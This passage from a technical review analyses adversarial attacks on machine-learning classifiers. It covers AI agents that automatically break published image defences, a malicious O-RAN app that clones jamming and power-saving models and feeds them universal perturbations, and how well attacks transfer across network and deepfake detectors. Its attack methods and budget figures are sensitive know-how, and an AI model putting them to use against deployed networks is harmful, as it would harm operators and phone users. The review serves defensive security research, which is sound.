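Part of the remaining gap probably has nothing to do with code. The collection of real defences includes several forms of adversarial training, which may be more robust. Against one of them, TRADES, the best agent in March lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%, and against four others accuracy stayed above 60%. The course exercises, by contrast, were designed for students to break. The highest achievable score on the real defences is therefore presumably well below 100%, so 37% understates the share of breakable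 defences that the agents broke.

Defences that people have already broken provide a fairer comparison. The benchmark includes six of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and in March 2025 the agents broke two of those six. One was k-winners-take-all, which passes on only the largest values in each layer and so makes the model's output jump unpredictably. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 2%. The other was mixup inference, which classifies blends of the input with other images. The agents did not break the other four, although the human attacks and their code had been public for five years. Carlini and colleagues also tried giving an agent the paper describing an existing attack, but this helped little.

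This benchmark seems to have no published results for 2026 models. Its public log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 figures are therefore probably too low for current models.

Related work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents, given a library of more than 30 published attack methods, wrote algorithms that outperformed every method in it. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and agents without the library did much worse. Agents therefore still depend heavily on earlier human research, but they depend less on an expert to apply it to each new target.

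### What human work remains

In March 2025, the language model cost from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. At a 13% success rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $4 per real defence broken, not counting the computer. A run, which apparently covered all 75 defences, took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

These sums leave out two kinds of human work. Researchers had to get each defence running before an agent could attack it, and they failed with most of the 211. They also supplied the four-stage plan, without which the agents broke few or no defences. When Carlini and colleagues gave three language models the code and the paper and asked for an attack, none succeeded, even with eight attempts per defence. When the models could see error messages and revise their code up to 30 times, they broke three defences in all. General-purpose coding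 agents did no better. The four-stage plan can be reused, however, and trying the agent on another defence costs a few dollars.

According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. An obscure defence may therefore never get a specialist's attention, but an agent can try to break it for a few dollars.

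### How far this applies to networks

All 75 targets are image classifiers, and none is part of a deployed network. The agents had white-box access, whereas the NetMasquerade attacker had only hard-label access. To use a similar agent against a traffic detector, an attacker would need a leaked or open-source copy of the detector, or a surrogate for it.

Traffic would also make the early stages harder. A detector typically turns packets into features by counting, sorting and averaging them in ordinary code, which resembles the image-processing code that stopped many agents. Detectors built from decision trees, such as NetBeacon, have no useful gradients.

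Attacks that use malicious traffic are also harder to check than attacks on images. An agent can improve an image attack by itself because measuring the classifier's accuracy takes only a moment. For malicious traffic, it would also have to produce valid packets and confirm that they still do harm, which may require a test network with a real victim machine. Modulation classifiers seem a more natural next target because a norm bound suits radio signals better than traffic.

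### Cheaper tests for new defences

The people who design defences can use the same agents, and they start with an advantage because they have the code, know how to run it and can rewrite it in the clean form that agents handle best. An outsider who obtains the same defence has to work with the original code.

A successful attack by an agent is conclusive for the version tested, since anyone can measure the accuracy again. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence is sound. Assume that 80% of new defences are breakable and that an agent breaks 40% of those. Among 100 defences, 20 are sound and 48 are breakable but survive, so 71% of the survivors are still breakable. If clean code raised the agent's success rate to 87%, about 10 breakable defences would survive, or 34% of the survivors. The 87% comes from exercises that may be easier for reasons other than clean code. Agents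 would be most useful for rejecting weak defences before publication, which would leave specialists more time for the rest.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least be tested against attacks designed by agents. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses agents to audit medical models, some of them hardened with adversarial training. People should stay involved for now, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that human testers often still did better than automated methods against defences for language models.

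The tools can also be hard to obtain. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which uses groups of cooperating agents to test language models, notes that most creators of adaptive attackers withhold their code or models for fear of misuse. Others then cannot repeat the tests on new models. AutoAdvExBench is public, so a designer of image defences can run it today, but someone defending a traffic or radio classifier would first have to build an equivalent.

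## Fooling control apps in an open radio network

A traffic detector that makes a mistake wrongly allows or blocks a single flow. When a model controls the network, one mistake can slow down every phone in a cell. O-RAN, an open design for mobile radio networks, lets operators run many such models, including ones supplied by companies other than the base-station maker.

The radio access network, which consists mainly of base stations, connects phones to a mobile operator's core systems. Traditionally, one vendor sold the base station as a closed unit, and its data stayed inside. O-RAN splits the base station into parts that different vendors can supply and connects them through standard interfaces. It also sends measurements to two controllers, where third-party apps use them to make decisions.

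xApps run on the near-real-time controller, in control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Within that time, the controller has to collect measurements, an xApp has to make a decision, and the base station has to receive the instruction. rApps run on the non-real-time controller, in loops that take more than 1 second and often several minutes or hours. An xApp might look for jamming, for example, while an rApp might switch off cells at quiet times to save power.

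The measurements include performance figures, such as the data rate and the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and can also include spectrograms, which are images of a radio signal's strength over time and frequency. The near-real-time controller keeps all of these in a database, which xApps read and write through a common interface called the shared data layer. An app that overwrites an entry before another app reads it can therefore change that app's input without touching its model.

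### An attacker inside the controller

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack of this kind on one xApp and one rApp. The attacker is a malicious app that the operator has already installed, perhaps because a supplier was hacked or because someone hid code that becomes active only after the security checks. The app has hard-label access to its target. It can read the target's inputs and output labels and overwrite the inputs, but it doesn't know the target's architecture or parameters.

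Gajjar and colleagues also describe outside attackers, such as a company that subscribes to the controller's analytics, but their experiments change data inside the controllers.

The malicious app only has to watch how its target labels the measurements the network already sends it, whereas NetMasquerade had to send probes through a detector to learn its decisions. Preparing the app's attack therefore creates no suspicious traffic.

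### Cloning the target

The attacker first trains a surrogate model to imitate the target, which Gajjar and colleagues call model cloning. The malicious app records pairs of inputs and labels and splits them into a training set and a validation set with the same proportion of each class. It then trains several architectures on the training set, lowering the learning rate when progress stalls and stopping when the validation loss no longer improves. It keeps the clone with the highest cloning accuracy, which is the share of validation inputs on which the clone agrees with the target.

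The target xApp is a small neural network that detects jamming in spectrograms of a phone's signal. Gajjar and colleagues cloned it using its labels for 3,000 spectrograms, half of them jammed. For the clone, they tried three well-known image networks (DenseNet, ResNet and MobileNet), a single-layer network (1L), and a model they call "Base".

In the xApp experiment, "Base" means a clone with the same architecture as the target, not the target itself, as the name might suggest. Its cloning accuracy was 0.989, whereas the target compared with itself would score 1. Gajjar and colleagues describe it as the best case for cloning. An attacker with hard-label access wouldn't know which architecture to copy, so the other four rows are a better guide to a black-box attack.

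Even those four clones had favourable conditions. The 3,000 spectrograms appear to be the whole collection that Gajjar and colleagues recorded for the experiment, including those used to train the target. A real attacker would have only the data that passed through the controller, with few examples of jamming because most networks are rarely jammed.

### One change for every input

The attacker can now run FGSM or PGD on the clone, but both compute a new change for each input and have to finish before the target reads it. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker computes one change beforehand and adds it to every input.

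Let C(x) be the label that the classifier gives to input x. The universal perturbation u has to satisfy

‖u‖ₚ ≤ ε and Pr(C(x + u) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ζ

The probability is over the inputs the target normally receives, and ζ is the largest share of those inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. With ζ = 0.2, for example, u has to change the label of at least 80% of inputs.

The algorithm starts with u = 0 and goes through the recorded inputs. When u already changes the label of an input xᵢ, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest extra change that would do so and adds it to u:

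Δuᵢ = argmin_r ‖r‖₂ subject to C(xᵢ + u + r) ≠ C(xᵢ)

u ← P(u + Δuᵢ)

As in PGD, the projection P keeps u within the budget ε. The algorithm repeats this until u fools enough of the inputs.

Suppose a simple classifier reports jamming when two features add up to 1 or more, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. The recorded inputs are (0.6, 0.5), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.7), all jammed. To bring the first to the threshold, the algorithm lowers both features by 0.05. The second input then adds up to 1.2, so the algorithm lowers both features by another 0.1. The third now adds up to 1.3 and would need another 0.15, for a total of 0.3 per feature, but the projection limits this to 0.2. The final change, (−0.2, −0.2), brings the sums to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2. It hides the jamming in the first two inputs but not in the third. (The example ignores the tiny extra amount needed to cross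 the threshold.)

For models with more than two classes, Gajjar and colleagues also use a targeted version, which replaces the condition with C(xᵢ + u + r) = t. The change to the input must then produce a particular label t, such as the one that does the most damage.

### How far the xApp's accuracy fell

The table shows the target's accuracy when Gajjar and colleagues used FGSM on each clone to compute the changes to the inputs. The numbers in brackets are the average perturbation distance (APD), their measure of how much the attack changed them.

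| Clone | Cloning accuracy | Per-input, ε = 0.2 | Universal, ε = 0.2 | Per-input, ε = 0.5 | Universal, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.989 | 0.058 (0.188) | 0.729 (0.060) | 0.017 (0.400) | 0.358 (0.151) |
| DenseNet | 0.996 | 0.662 (0.194) | 0.892 (0.064) | 0.221 (0.413) | 0.373 (0.159) |
| ResNet | 0.988 | 0.503 (0.194) | 0.933 (0.067) | 0.258 (0.414) | 0.764 (0.168) |
| MobileNet | 0.828 | 0.636 (0.194) | 0.927 (0.063) | 0.382 (0.414) | 0.598 (0.159) |
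| 1L | 0.623 | 0.810 (0.194) | 0.974 (0.049) | 0.472 (0.425) | 0.720 (0.122) |

Gajjar and colleagues define the APD over N altered inputs as

APD = (1/N) · Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖₂

The formula for APD gives the average straight-line length of the change, but the numbers in the table don't fit it. A spectrogram has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. FGSM with ε = 0.2 moves almost all of them by 0.2, which gives a length of about 44, not the 0.19 in the table. The table apparently shows the average change per value instead. If the values run from 0 to 1, an APD of 0.159 would mean the attack changed them by an average of 16% of the full scale.

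At ε = 0.5, attacks made with the DenseNet clone reduced the target's accuracy to 0.221 when each input got its own perturbation and to 0.373 when all inputs got the same one. The universal perturbation did less damage but was also much smaller, with an APD of 0.159 compared with 0.413. FGSM, the per-input attack, changes nearly every value by the full ε, while the universal perturbation does so only in some places. Comparing the two at the same ε therefore favours FGSM.

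A fairer comparison uses changes of similar average size, such as the universal change at ε = 0.5 and the per-input change at ε = 0.2. With DenseNet, the universal change does more damage, reducing accuracy to 0.373, compared with 0.662 for the per-input change. Gajjar and colleagues write that this holds for all the cloned architectures, but their results for ResNet and Base show the opposite. With ResNet, accuracy was 0.764 under the universal change and 0.503 under the per-input change, and the gap was wider with Base. The average advantage they report for universal changes, 3.9 percentage points, matches the average for the four clones other than Base. That average includes a gain of 29 points for DenseNet and a loss of 26 for ResNet.

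Universal changes also need a large budget. At ε = 0.2, the target still labelled at least 89% of inputs correctly for every clone except Base. The per-input attack did better at this budget, reducing accuracy to about 50% with ResNet, the strongest of the four realistic clones.

Cloning accuracy poorly predicts which clone will produce an effective attack. ResNet agreed with the target on 98.8% of inputs but produced the least effective universal change at ε = 0.5, while MobileNet agreed on only 82.8% and produced a much more effective one. Two models can give the same labels to ordinary inputs and still react differently to a small change. DenseNet had the highest cloning accuracy and was also the best of the four for universal changes, but the attacker could not have relied on accuracy to identify the best clone.

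### What the attacker gains by knowing the model

Earlier studies of interference xApps gave the attacker white-box access. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, were the first to attack an xApp this way. Their malicious xApp used FGSM or PGD to alter stored images of the signal. On simulated signals, PGD with ε = 0.04 reduced the target's accuracy from 99.9% to zero. They also simulated the mobile network, so the loss of capacity they report wasn't measured on real radio equipment.

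In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested two xApps using real transmissions between a phone and a base station, with a jammer nearby. One xApp reads spectrograms and the other reads four performance figures. With ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the first and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the second.

At the same ε, the per-input attacks by Gajjar and colleagues were much weaker. The target's accuracy was 0.872 under attacks made with DenseNet and 0.707 with ResNet, but only 0.220 with Base, which shares the target's architecture. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different collections of spectrograms, but it suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the architecture has to make much larger changes.

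Gajjar and colleagues nevertheless consider their black-box attack comparable to the white-box one because it needed an ε only 0.09 higher. That difference isn't small, given that Chiejina and colleagues tested no ε above 0.1.

### The time limit and the over-the-air test

Computing one FGSM change took 1.4 seconds with the MobileNet clone and 4 seconds with DenseNet, both over the near-real-time controller's one-second limit. As a result, 64.5% of spectrograms would pass unaltered with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. Judging by these shares, a new spectrogram arrives about every half second, which fits the 546 milliseconds that Chiejina and colleagues measured for a full control loop. At that rate, the attacker would need only about 25 minutes to record 3,000 labels.

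The delays shift the comparison in the table in favour of the universal changes. If the target labels the unaltered spectrograms correctly, the per-input attack with the DenseNet clone at ε = 0.5 reduces its overall accuracy only to about 90%, and the attack with the MobileNet clone to about 78%. The universal changes from the same clones reduce it to 37% and 60%, respectively, because the malicious app only has to add stored numbers to each spectrogram.

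The time limit is less of an obstacle for small models. The white-box attack by Chiejina and colleagues also computed a change for each input, but it used the target's own model, which has only about 164,000 parameters, and was fast enough to damage the network. FGSM did slightly more harm than five-step PGD, which they attribute to the extra time PGD needs. An attacker could therefore also try to meet the time limit with a smaller clone or faster hardware, but the smallest clone, 1L, was the weakest in per-input attacks.

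For the over-the-air test, Gajjar and colleagues built a base station, a phone and a jammer from software radios and connected them to a near-real-time controller. The xApp's decision determines how the base station chooses its modulation and coding scheme, which sets how many bits the phone packs into each radio symbol and how much error protection it adds. If the xApp detects jamming, the base station adapts the scheme to the conditions. Otherwise, it keeps a fixed scheme, which is fast on a clean channel but produces many errors on a jammed one.

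The universal change made the xApp miss the jamming, so the base station kept the fixed scheme. More data blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell. The per-input attack's effect varied because the xApp sometimes received an unaltered spectrogram and made the right decision. Gajjar and colleagues show the damage as distribution curves and give no averages. They used the MobileNet clone for both attacks because DenseNet was too slow for the per-input one. Speed doesn't matter for the universal attack, so the stronger DenseNet change might have done more damage there.

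In this test, the malicious app inside the controller prevents the network from countering a jammer but doesn't slow the network by itself. The attacker therefore also needs a transmitter within range of the base station.

### Switching off busy cells

The second target, a power-saving rApp, decides when to switch cells on and off. In each sector, one coverage cell serves a wide area and two smaller capacity cells help when traffic is heavy. The rApp receives the share of radio resources in use in these cells and their neighbours. It then chooses one of six actions, which switch the first capacity cell, the second or both on or off.

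Gajjar and colleagues trained the model on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes, and attacked it with targeted universal changes. The table shows how often the rApp chose the attacker's target action and how often it chose any wrong action.

| Clone | Cloning accuracy | Wanted action, ε = 0.2 | Any wrong action, ε = 0.2 | Wanted action, ε = 0.5 | Any wrong action, ε = 0.5 |
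|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.998 | 41.2% | 66.4% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 0.996 | 11.4% | 34.6% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 0.998 | 37.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet | 0.994 | 0.0% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 63.8% |
| 1L | 0.845 | 18.6% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

DenseNet was the best of the four realistic clones for universal changes to the xApp, but it was the worst here at ε = 0.5, even though it agreed with the rApp on 99.4% of inputs. Raising ε didn't always help either. With DenseNet, the attack produced the wanted action 1.7% of the time at ε = 0.1, 0% at 0.2 and 44.6% at 0.3. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that clipping the altered values to the permitted range sometimes cancels the effect. They call the attack on Base white-box in this experiment, but Base's cloning accuracy is again below 1, so Base also appears to be a clone with the target's architecture.

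A budget of 0.5 is large. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, it lets the attacker report a cell at 80% load as one at 30%. The APD here can't be compared with the xApp's, because it ranges from about 1.2 to 1.7 at ε = 0.5. An average change per value couldn't exceed the budget, so these numbers probably measure the length of the whole change, as in the formula.

Time matters less for an rApp, but it still limits a per-input attack on a large network. PGD with the DenseNet clone took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. If new data arrive every 15 minutes, the attacker can alter about 250 inputs per interval. PGD produced the attacker's chosen action more often than the universal change did, so an attacker targeting a few dozen cells would probably prefer it.

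Gajjar and colleagues measured the effect on the network in an emulator from the test-equipment maker Keysight, which simulated one base station with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the coverage cell, which was already serving others, and throughput dropped abruptly. As with the xApp, they plotted the result as a curve and gave no percentage.

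The xApp and the rApp both control the network, but their models are classifiers that choose from fixed labels. The experiments therefore add more to the known damage from familiar attacks than to the range of tasks known to be vulnerable. Gajjar and colleagues leave reinforcement learning models, such as those for traffic steering, to future work.

### Why two studies disagree about the best defence

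Gajjar and colleagues tested adversarial training and defensive distillation, neither of which slows down the finished model. Defensive distillation first trains a "teacher" model and then trains a "student" to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The teacher computes the probability of class i from its raw scores z as

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature T makes these probabilities less extreme. For two classes with scores of 4 and 0, T = 1 gives 98% and 2%, while T = 10 gives 60% and 40%. Learning from the softer values should make the student react less sharply to small changes in the input.

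In the white-box study by Chiejina and colleagues, distillation worked better than adversarial training. It restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for performance figures, while adversarial training helped little with spectrograms. Gajjar and colleagues found adversarial training more effective on the xApp. Their attack needed an APD only 0.05 higher than before to overcome distillation, but 0.16 higher to overcome adversarial training.

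One likely reason is that the two groups did their adversarial training differently. Chiejina and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples with ε = 0.02, although their attacks went up to 0.1. Gajjar and colleagues used seven values from 0.02 to 0.5, which added 10,500 adversarial examples to 1,500 ordinary ones. They also generated the examples with a DenseNet clone like the attacker's, so the model was trained on much the same attack that it later faced.

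The white-box setting probably also helped distillation. Distillation can cause gradient masking, which hinders a white-box attacker, but a clone trained only on the target's labels has usable gradients of its own. Gajjar and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The success of distillation in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it would protect an xApp against an attacker who can record the xApp's decisions.

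The attack also succeeded against adversarial training, at an APD of 0.35, but a change that moves the average value by about a third of the full scale should be easier to detect automatically. Gajjar and colleagues recommend monitoring the shared data for anomalies but did not test this. For the rApp, adversarial training was again better overall, although distillation did better at small budgets.

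### Would a malicious app get write access?

O-RAN's security rules make this attack harder but don't rule it out. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body behind the design, writes the rules, and the European standards institute ETSI has republished them. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) requires the near-real-time controller to authenticate each xApp and authorise it before it can fetch or store shared data. Each xApp also has a certificate containing its identifier.

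These rules block outsiders, but the attacker in these experiments is an installed app with a valid certificate. Its attack depends on whether it has permission to overwrite measurements that another app uses. Authentication is mandatory, but ETSI includes only "as a guideline" the principle that an xApp should have no more permissions than it needs.

An operator who follows the guideline would let most apps read the measurements but not alter them. The attack then works only if someone sets the permissions wrongly or if the malicious app has a legitimate reason to alter the data. The second case is plausible. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of an rApp that combines measurements for other apps to use, and in the system built by Chiejina and colleagues, a separate program turns raw radio samples into the spectrograms that xApps read. An attacker who compromised the supplier of such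 a program could alter the data without breaking any access rule.

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) lists malicious xApps, missing authorisation checks and failures of the isolation between apps among the threats. It also warns that an rApp from a trusted source may contain a deliberate backdoor. The designers take these threats seriously, but the list doesn't show that anyone has carried them out. Gajjar and colleagues cite data leaks at Virgin Media O2, NTT Com and SK Telecom as evidence that phone companies make security mistakes, but none of these leaks, as they describe them, involved an app that rewrote data in an O-RAN controller. In all three laboratory studies, the researchers gave the malicious app write access themselves, so the experiments show what it can do with that access but not how easily it would get it.

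An attacker with write access may not need adversarial examples. Without a clone or a gradient, the malicious xApp could replace a jammed spectrogram with an old, clean one, and a malicious rApp could report that busy cells are empty. According to ETSI, xApps can also change how the network treats a cell or a particular phone, so a malicious xApp with such rights could do harm directly. Small changes to the stored data are worth the effort only if the operator runs checks that would expose cruder tampering, and none of the three studies tested such a check.

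The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) now requires the near-real-time controller to validate data arriving from the base station, but this doesn't help when an app alters the data after they have entered the database. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes a proposal to detect unauthorised modifications by comparing running apps with trusted reference versions. The comparison would therefore miss an app that was already malicious when the operator approved it.

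Stricter write permissions would be more effective against the attacks in these experiments. The O-RAN ALLIANCE already includes least-privilege access among its key controls. If only the program that produces a measurement could write it, other apps could no longer alter the target's inputs through the shared data layer, though they could still clone the target by watching it.

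## Transfer between models trained on different data and architectures

A malicious app inside an O-RAN controller can clone its target because it sees the target's labels. Many attackers can't see those labels, so they have to train a surrogate on data from somewhere else, guess the target's architecture, and hope the same adversarial examples fool both models. In 2023, Wang, Sun and colleagues expected such attacks to improve. It is hard to tell whether they have, partly because researchers mean very different things by "different data".

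### Early tests on botnet traffic and domain names

*Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer between classifiers of three kinds of network data. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, recorded in normal use and after infection by the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets. The DGA collection contains domain names from popular websites and domain names that malware generated to reach its controllers. RIPE Atlas contains measurements from sensors across the internet.

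Nowroozi and colleagues arranged the data as 64 × 64 grids and trained two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on each collection. One network has nine convolutional layers and the other has fifteen. They ran five attacks on one network, the surrogate, and tried 250 altered inputs on another, the target. The attacks include PGD, I-FGSM (a repeated version of FGSM) and JSMA (which changes only the most influential features). They counted a transfer as successful if more than half of the altered inputs fooled the target.

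| Difference between surrogate and target | Attack runs that fooled the surrogate | Runs that also fooled the target more than half the time | Highest success rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 35 | 6 | 100% |
| Data | 34 | 0 | 20% |
| Both | 19 | 0 | 4% |

(These counts come from the individual results. Nowroozi and colleagues mention five successful transfers in their text, but a sixth reached 50.2%.)

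The attacks' failure to transfer between models trained on different data offers limited reassurance, because the three datasets belong to different tasks. There is no obvious reason why an attack that hides botnet traffic would also make a malicious domain name look harmless. A real attacker would more likely train a surrogate for the target's own task on traffic from another network, which this experiment doesn't cover.

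Transfer between architectures was erratic. On domain names, I-FGSM examples from the fifteen-layer network fooled the nine-layer one 100% of the time with two settings but 41% with a third, although the three settings made changes of almost equal size. In the opposite direction, none of the three exceeded 1%. These results may depend on the particular trained networks, since Nowroozi and colleagues appear to have trained each network only once. Computing time didn't explain success either. One of the settings that reached 100% took 45 minutes for 250 examples, and the other took more than seven hours.

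As a defence, Nowroozi and colleagues replaced the target with an LSTM, a network that reads its input as a sequence. JSMA's success rate fell from 99.6% to 23.6% in one test, and the success rate of another attack, L-BFGS, fell from 63% to 0.1% in a different test. But the surrogates were still convolutional networks. An attacker who suspected an LSTM could train one as the surrogate, so the protection depends on keeping the architecture secret.

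In a follow-up, *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) tried to make the attacks transfer better. Standard attack software looks for the smallest change that works, so the altered input ends up just past the surrogate's decision boundary. If the target's boundary lies slightly further away, the attack fails. Their algorithm keeps changing the input until it is a chosen distance past the surrogate's boundary, as long as the total change stays within the budget.

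The study used two collections of malicious and ordinary traffic, CIC and UNSW, so its test of transfer across different data is closer to a real attacker's problem. It reports better transfer for FGSM, JSMA, L-BFGS and other attacks. However, the published algorithm checks the target model's output while it searches, which an attacker without access to the target can't do. The classifiers also reached 100% accuracy on UNSW, which suggests the task was unusually easy.

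The attacks in both studies changed the numbers in the classifiers' inputs. A real attacker would still have to turn those numbers into valid packets or domain names, and some of the attacks that succeeded in the studies might fail at this step.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

A simple approximation shows what transfer depends on. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the input x, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss, L_t. The attacker can compute only g_s and takes a step of length ε in that direction:

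δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖₂

If the step is small, the target's loss changes roughly in a straight line, so

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + g_t · δ = L_t(x) + ε · ‖g_t‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker follows g_t itself, which makes the cosine 1 and raises the loss by ε · ‖g_t‖₂. With a cosine of 0.2, the same step achieves only a fifth of that. To achieve the full increase, the attacker needs a budget ε′ for which

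ε′ · ‖g_t‖₂ · 0.2 = ε · ‖g_t‖₂, so ε′ = 5ε

For a radio signal, five times the amplitude means 25 times the power, or about 14 dB more. The attack on Wi-Fi fingerprinting that worked at around −18 dB would then need about −4 dB, which is 40% of the signal's power instead of 1.6%.

FGSM moves every feature by the same amount, so its success depends on how often the signs of the slopes agree. If they agree on features that account for 60% of the target's total slope and disagree on the rest, the target's loss rises by 60% − 40% = 20% of what a white-box FGSM attack would achieve, and the attacker again needs five times the budget.

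A cosine of 0.2 is stronger evidence that two models have learned related patterns when the input has more features, because two random directions in a space with d features typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d. For a detector with 80 flow features, this is about ±0.11, so 0.2 isn't far above chance. For a spectrogram with 49,152 values, it is about ±0.0045, so 0.2 would be strong evidence. If the cosine is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss and makes the correct answer more secure.

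This formula fits the more general account that *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) takes from earlier work by Demontis and colleagues. In that account, transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient (‖g_t‖₂), how well the surrogate's and target's gradients align (cos θ), and how much the loss that the attacker optimises varies. The third factor matters because a surrogate with a very uneven loss can lead the attack towards a weakness that no other model has.

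Cox and Bunzel also cite Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 estimate that transferable examples can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions such regions have, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap. Models trained for the same task also tend to rely on some of the same patterns in the data, which is one reason their gradients can align.

The approximation works only for small steps because the slopes change over longer distances, as they did for the toy detector when FGSM made the packets too small. The fivefold budget is therefore a rough guide, since it assumes the loss keeps rising at the same rate over a step five times as long. A higher loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong label if the input started far from the decision boundary.

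The formula fails completely when the target has no useful gradient, as with defences that round their inputs and detectors built from decision trees. Adversarial examples crafted on a neural surrogate may still fool such a target, but the cosine can't predict how often.

### Four combinations of data and architecture

In 2023, Alecci and colleagues introduced DUMB ("Dataset soUrce, Model architecture and Balance"), a systematic way to test transfer. It compares attacks according to whether the attacker and defender share the same data source, architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases. Holding class balance fixed leaves four: same data and architecture, different architecture only, different data only, and both different. Marchiori and colleagues extended the method to adversarially trained models in 2025.

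*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applies the four cases to detectors of deepfakes, which are images of faces that AI has altered or generated. The paper compares five detectors and three attacks, and limits the attacks to changing each pixel value by at most 9/255. FPBA, an attack meant for detectors of AI-generated images, exploits an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

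| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and model | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| New model | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| New data | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Both new | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD lost only about 10 percentage points when the architecture changed. The last two rows are harder to interpret because Serrano and colleagues trained all surrogates and targets on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. "New data" means only that the attacked images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2.

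In the third row, the attack runs on the target itself, so this is a white-box attack on unfamiliar images. Oddly, PGD succeeded only 65.1% of the time there, slightly less than with a different surrogate, possibly because the detectors already misjudged many of these images and the attack accidentally corrected some of the mistakes.

The success rates also include images that a detector would have misclassified without any attack. On an evenly mixed set of real and fake images, a detector guessing at random would be wrong about half the time, so rates of 45% to 52% on Celeb-DF-V2 are a poor measure of how much harm FGSM and FPBA did.

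As a defence, Serrano and colleagues retrained each detector on adversarial examples from all three attacks and all five architectures. On FaceForensics++, whose images were familiar to the detectors, the average attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 5.2% with the same model and from 68.7% to 6.2% with a new one. On Celeb-DF-V2, whose images were new to them, it rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3% with the same model and from 55.8% to 57.0% with a new one. Testing only on familiar images would therefore have made the defence look almost completely effective.

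### Which similarities help the attacker

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining is earlier training on a general task, here recognising either everyday objects or faces. Four of the training sets each contain one family of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contains all four.

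Mamede and colleagues used each detector to craft adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59 detectors. The attacks were a version of AutoAttack and CW-EOT, which searches for a change that still works after slight random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. The table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the attack success rate when the other measured properties stayed the same.

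| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Mamede and colleagues counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate these numbers. No single property matters most for every attack. Copying the target's architecture helps AutoAttack most, while CW-EOT gains more from the right pretraining or training data. But they trained only one detector for each combination, so chance differences between training runs may have influenced the estimates. All the training sets drew on the same source videos, and data from an unrelated source might make transfer harder still.

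With a surrogate chosen at random, AutoAttack had an average success rate of 7.2% and CW-EOT 19.5%. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the share of images that at least one combination of surrogate and attack could get past each target. This averaged 64.5% even without surrogates that had the target's architecture or all of its manipulated training images, and 96.4% when any other detector could be a surrogate.

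An attacker can reach these higher rates only by finding out which version of an image works. For a target trained on one family of manipulation, the stricter rules leave 30 surrogates, and two attacks on each give 60 versions of every image. At least one of the 60 works for 64.5% of images, but the attacker may have to submit them all to find it. A method that is supposed to need no queries can therefore need dozens per image, and a network operator might notice so many failures.

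The extra versions also help less than their number suggests. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 60 tries would succeed on about 95% of images. The figure under the stricter rules is lower, which suggests that the successes are concentrated on certain images or targets.

### What carries over to networks

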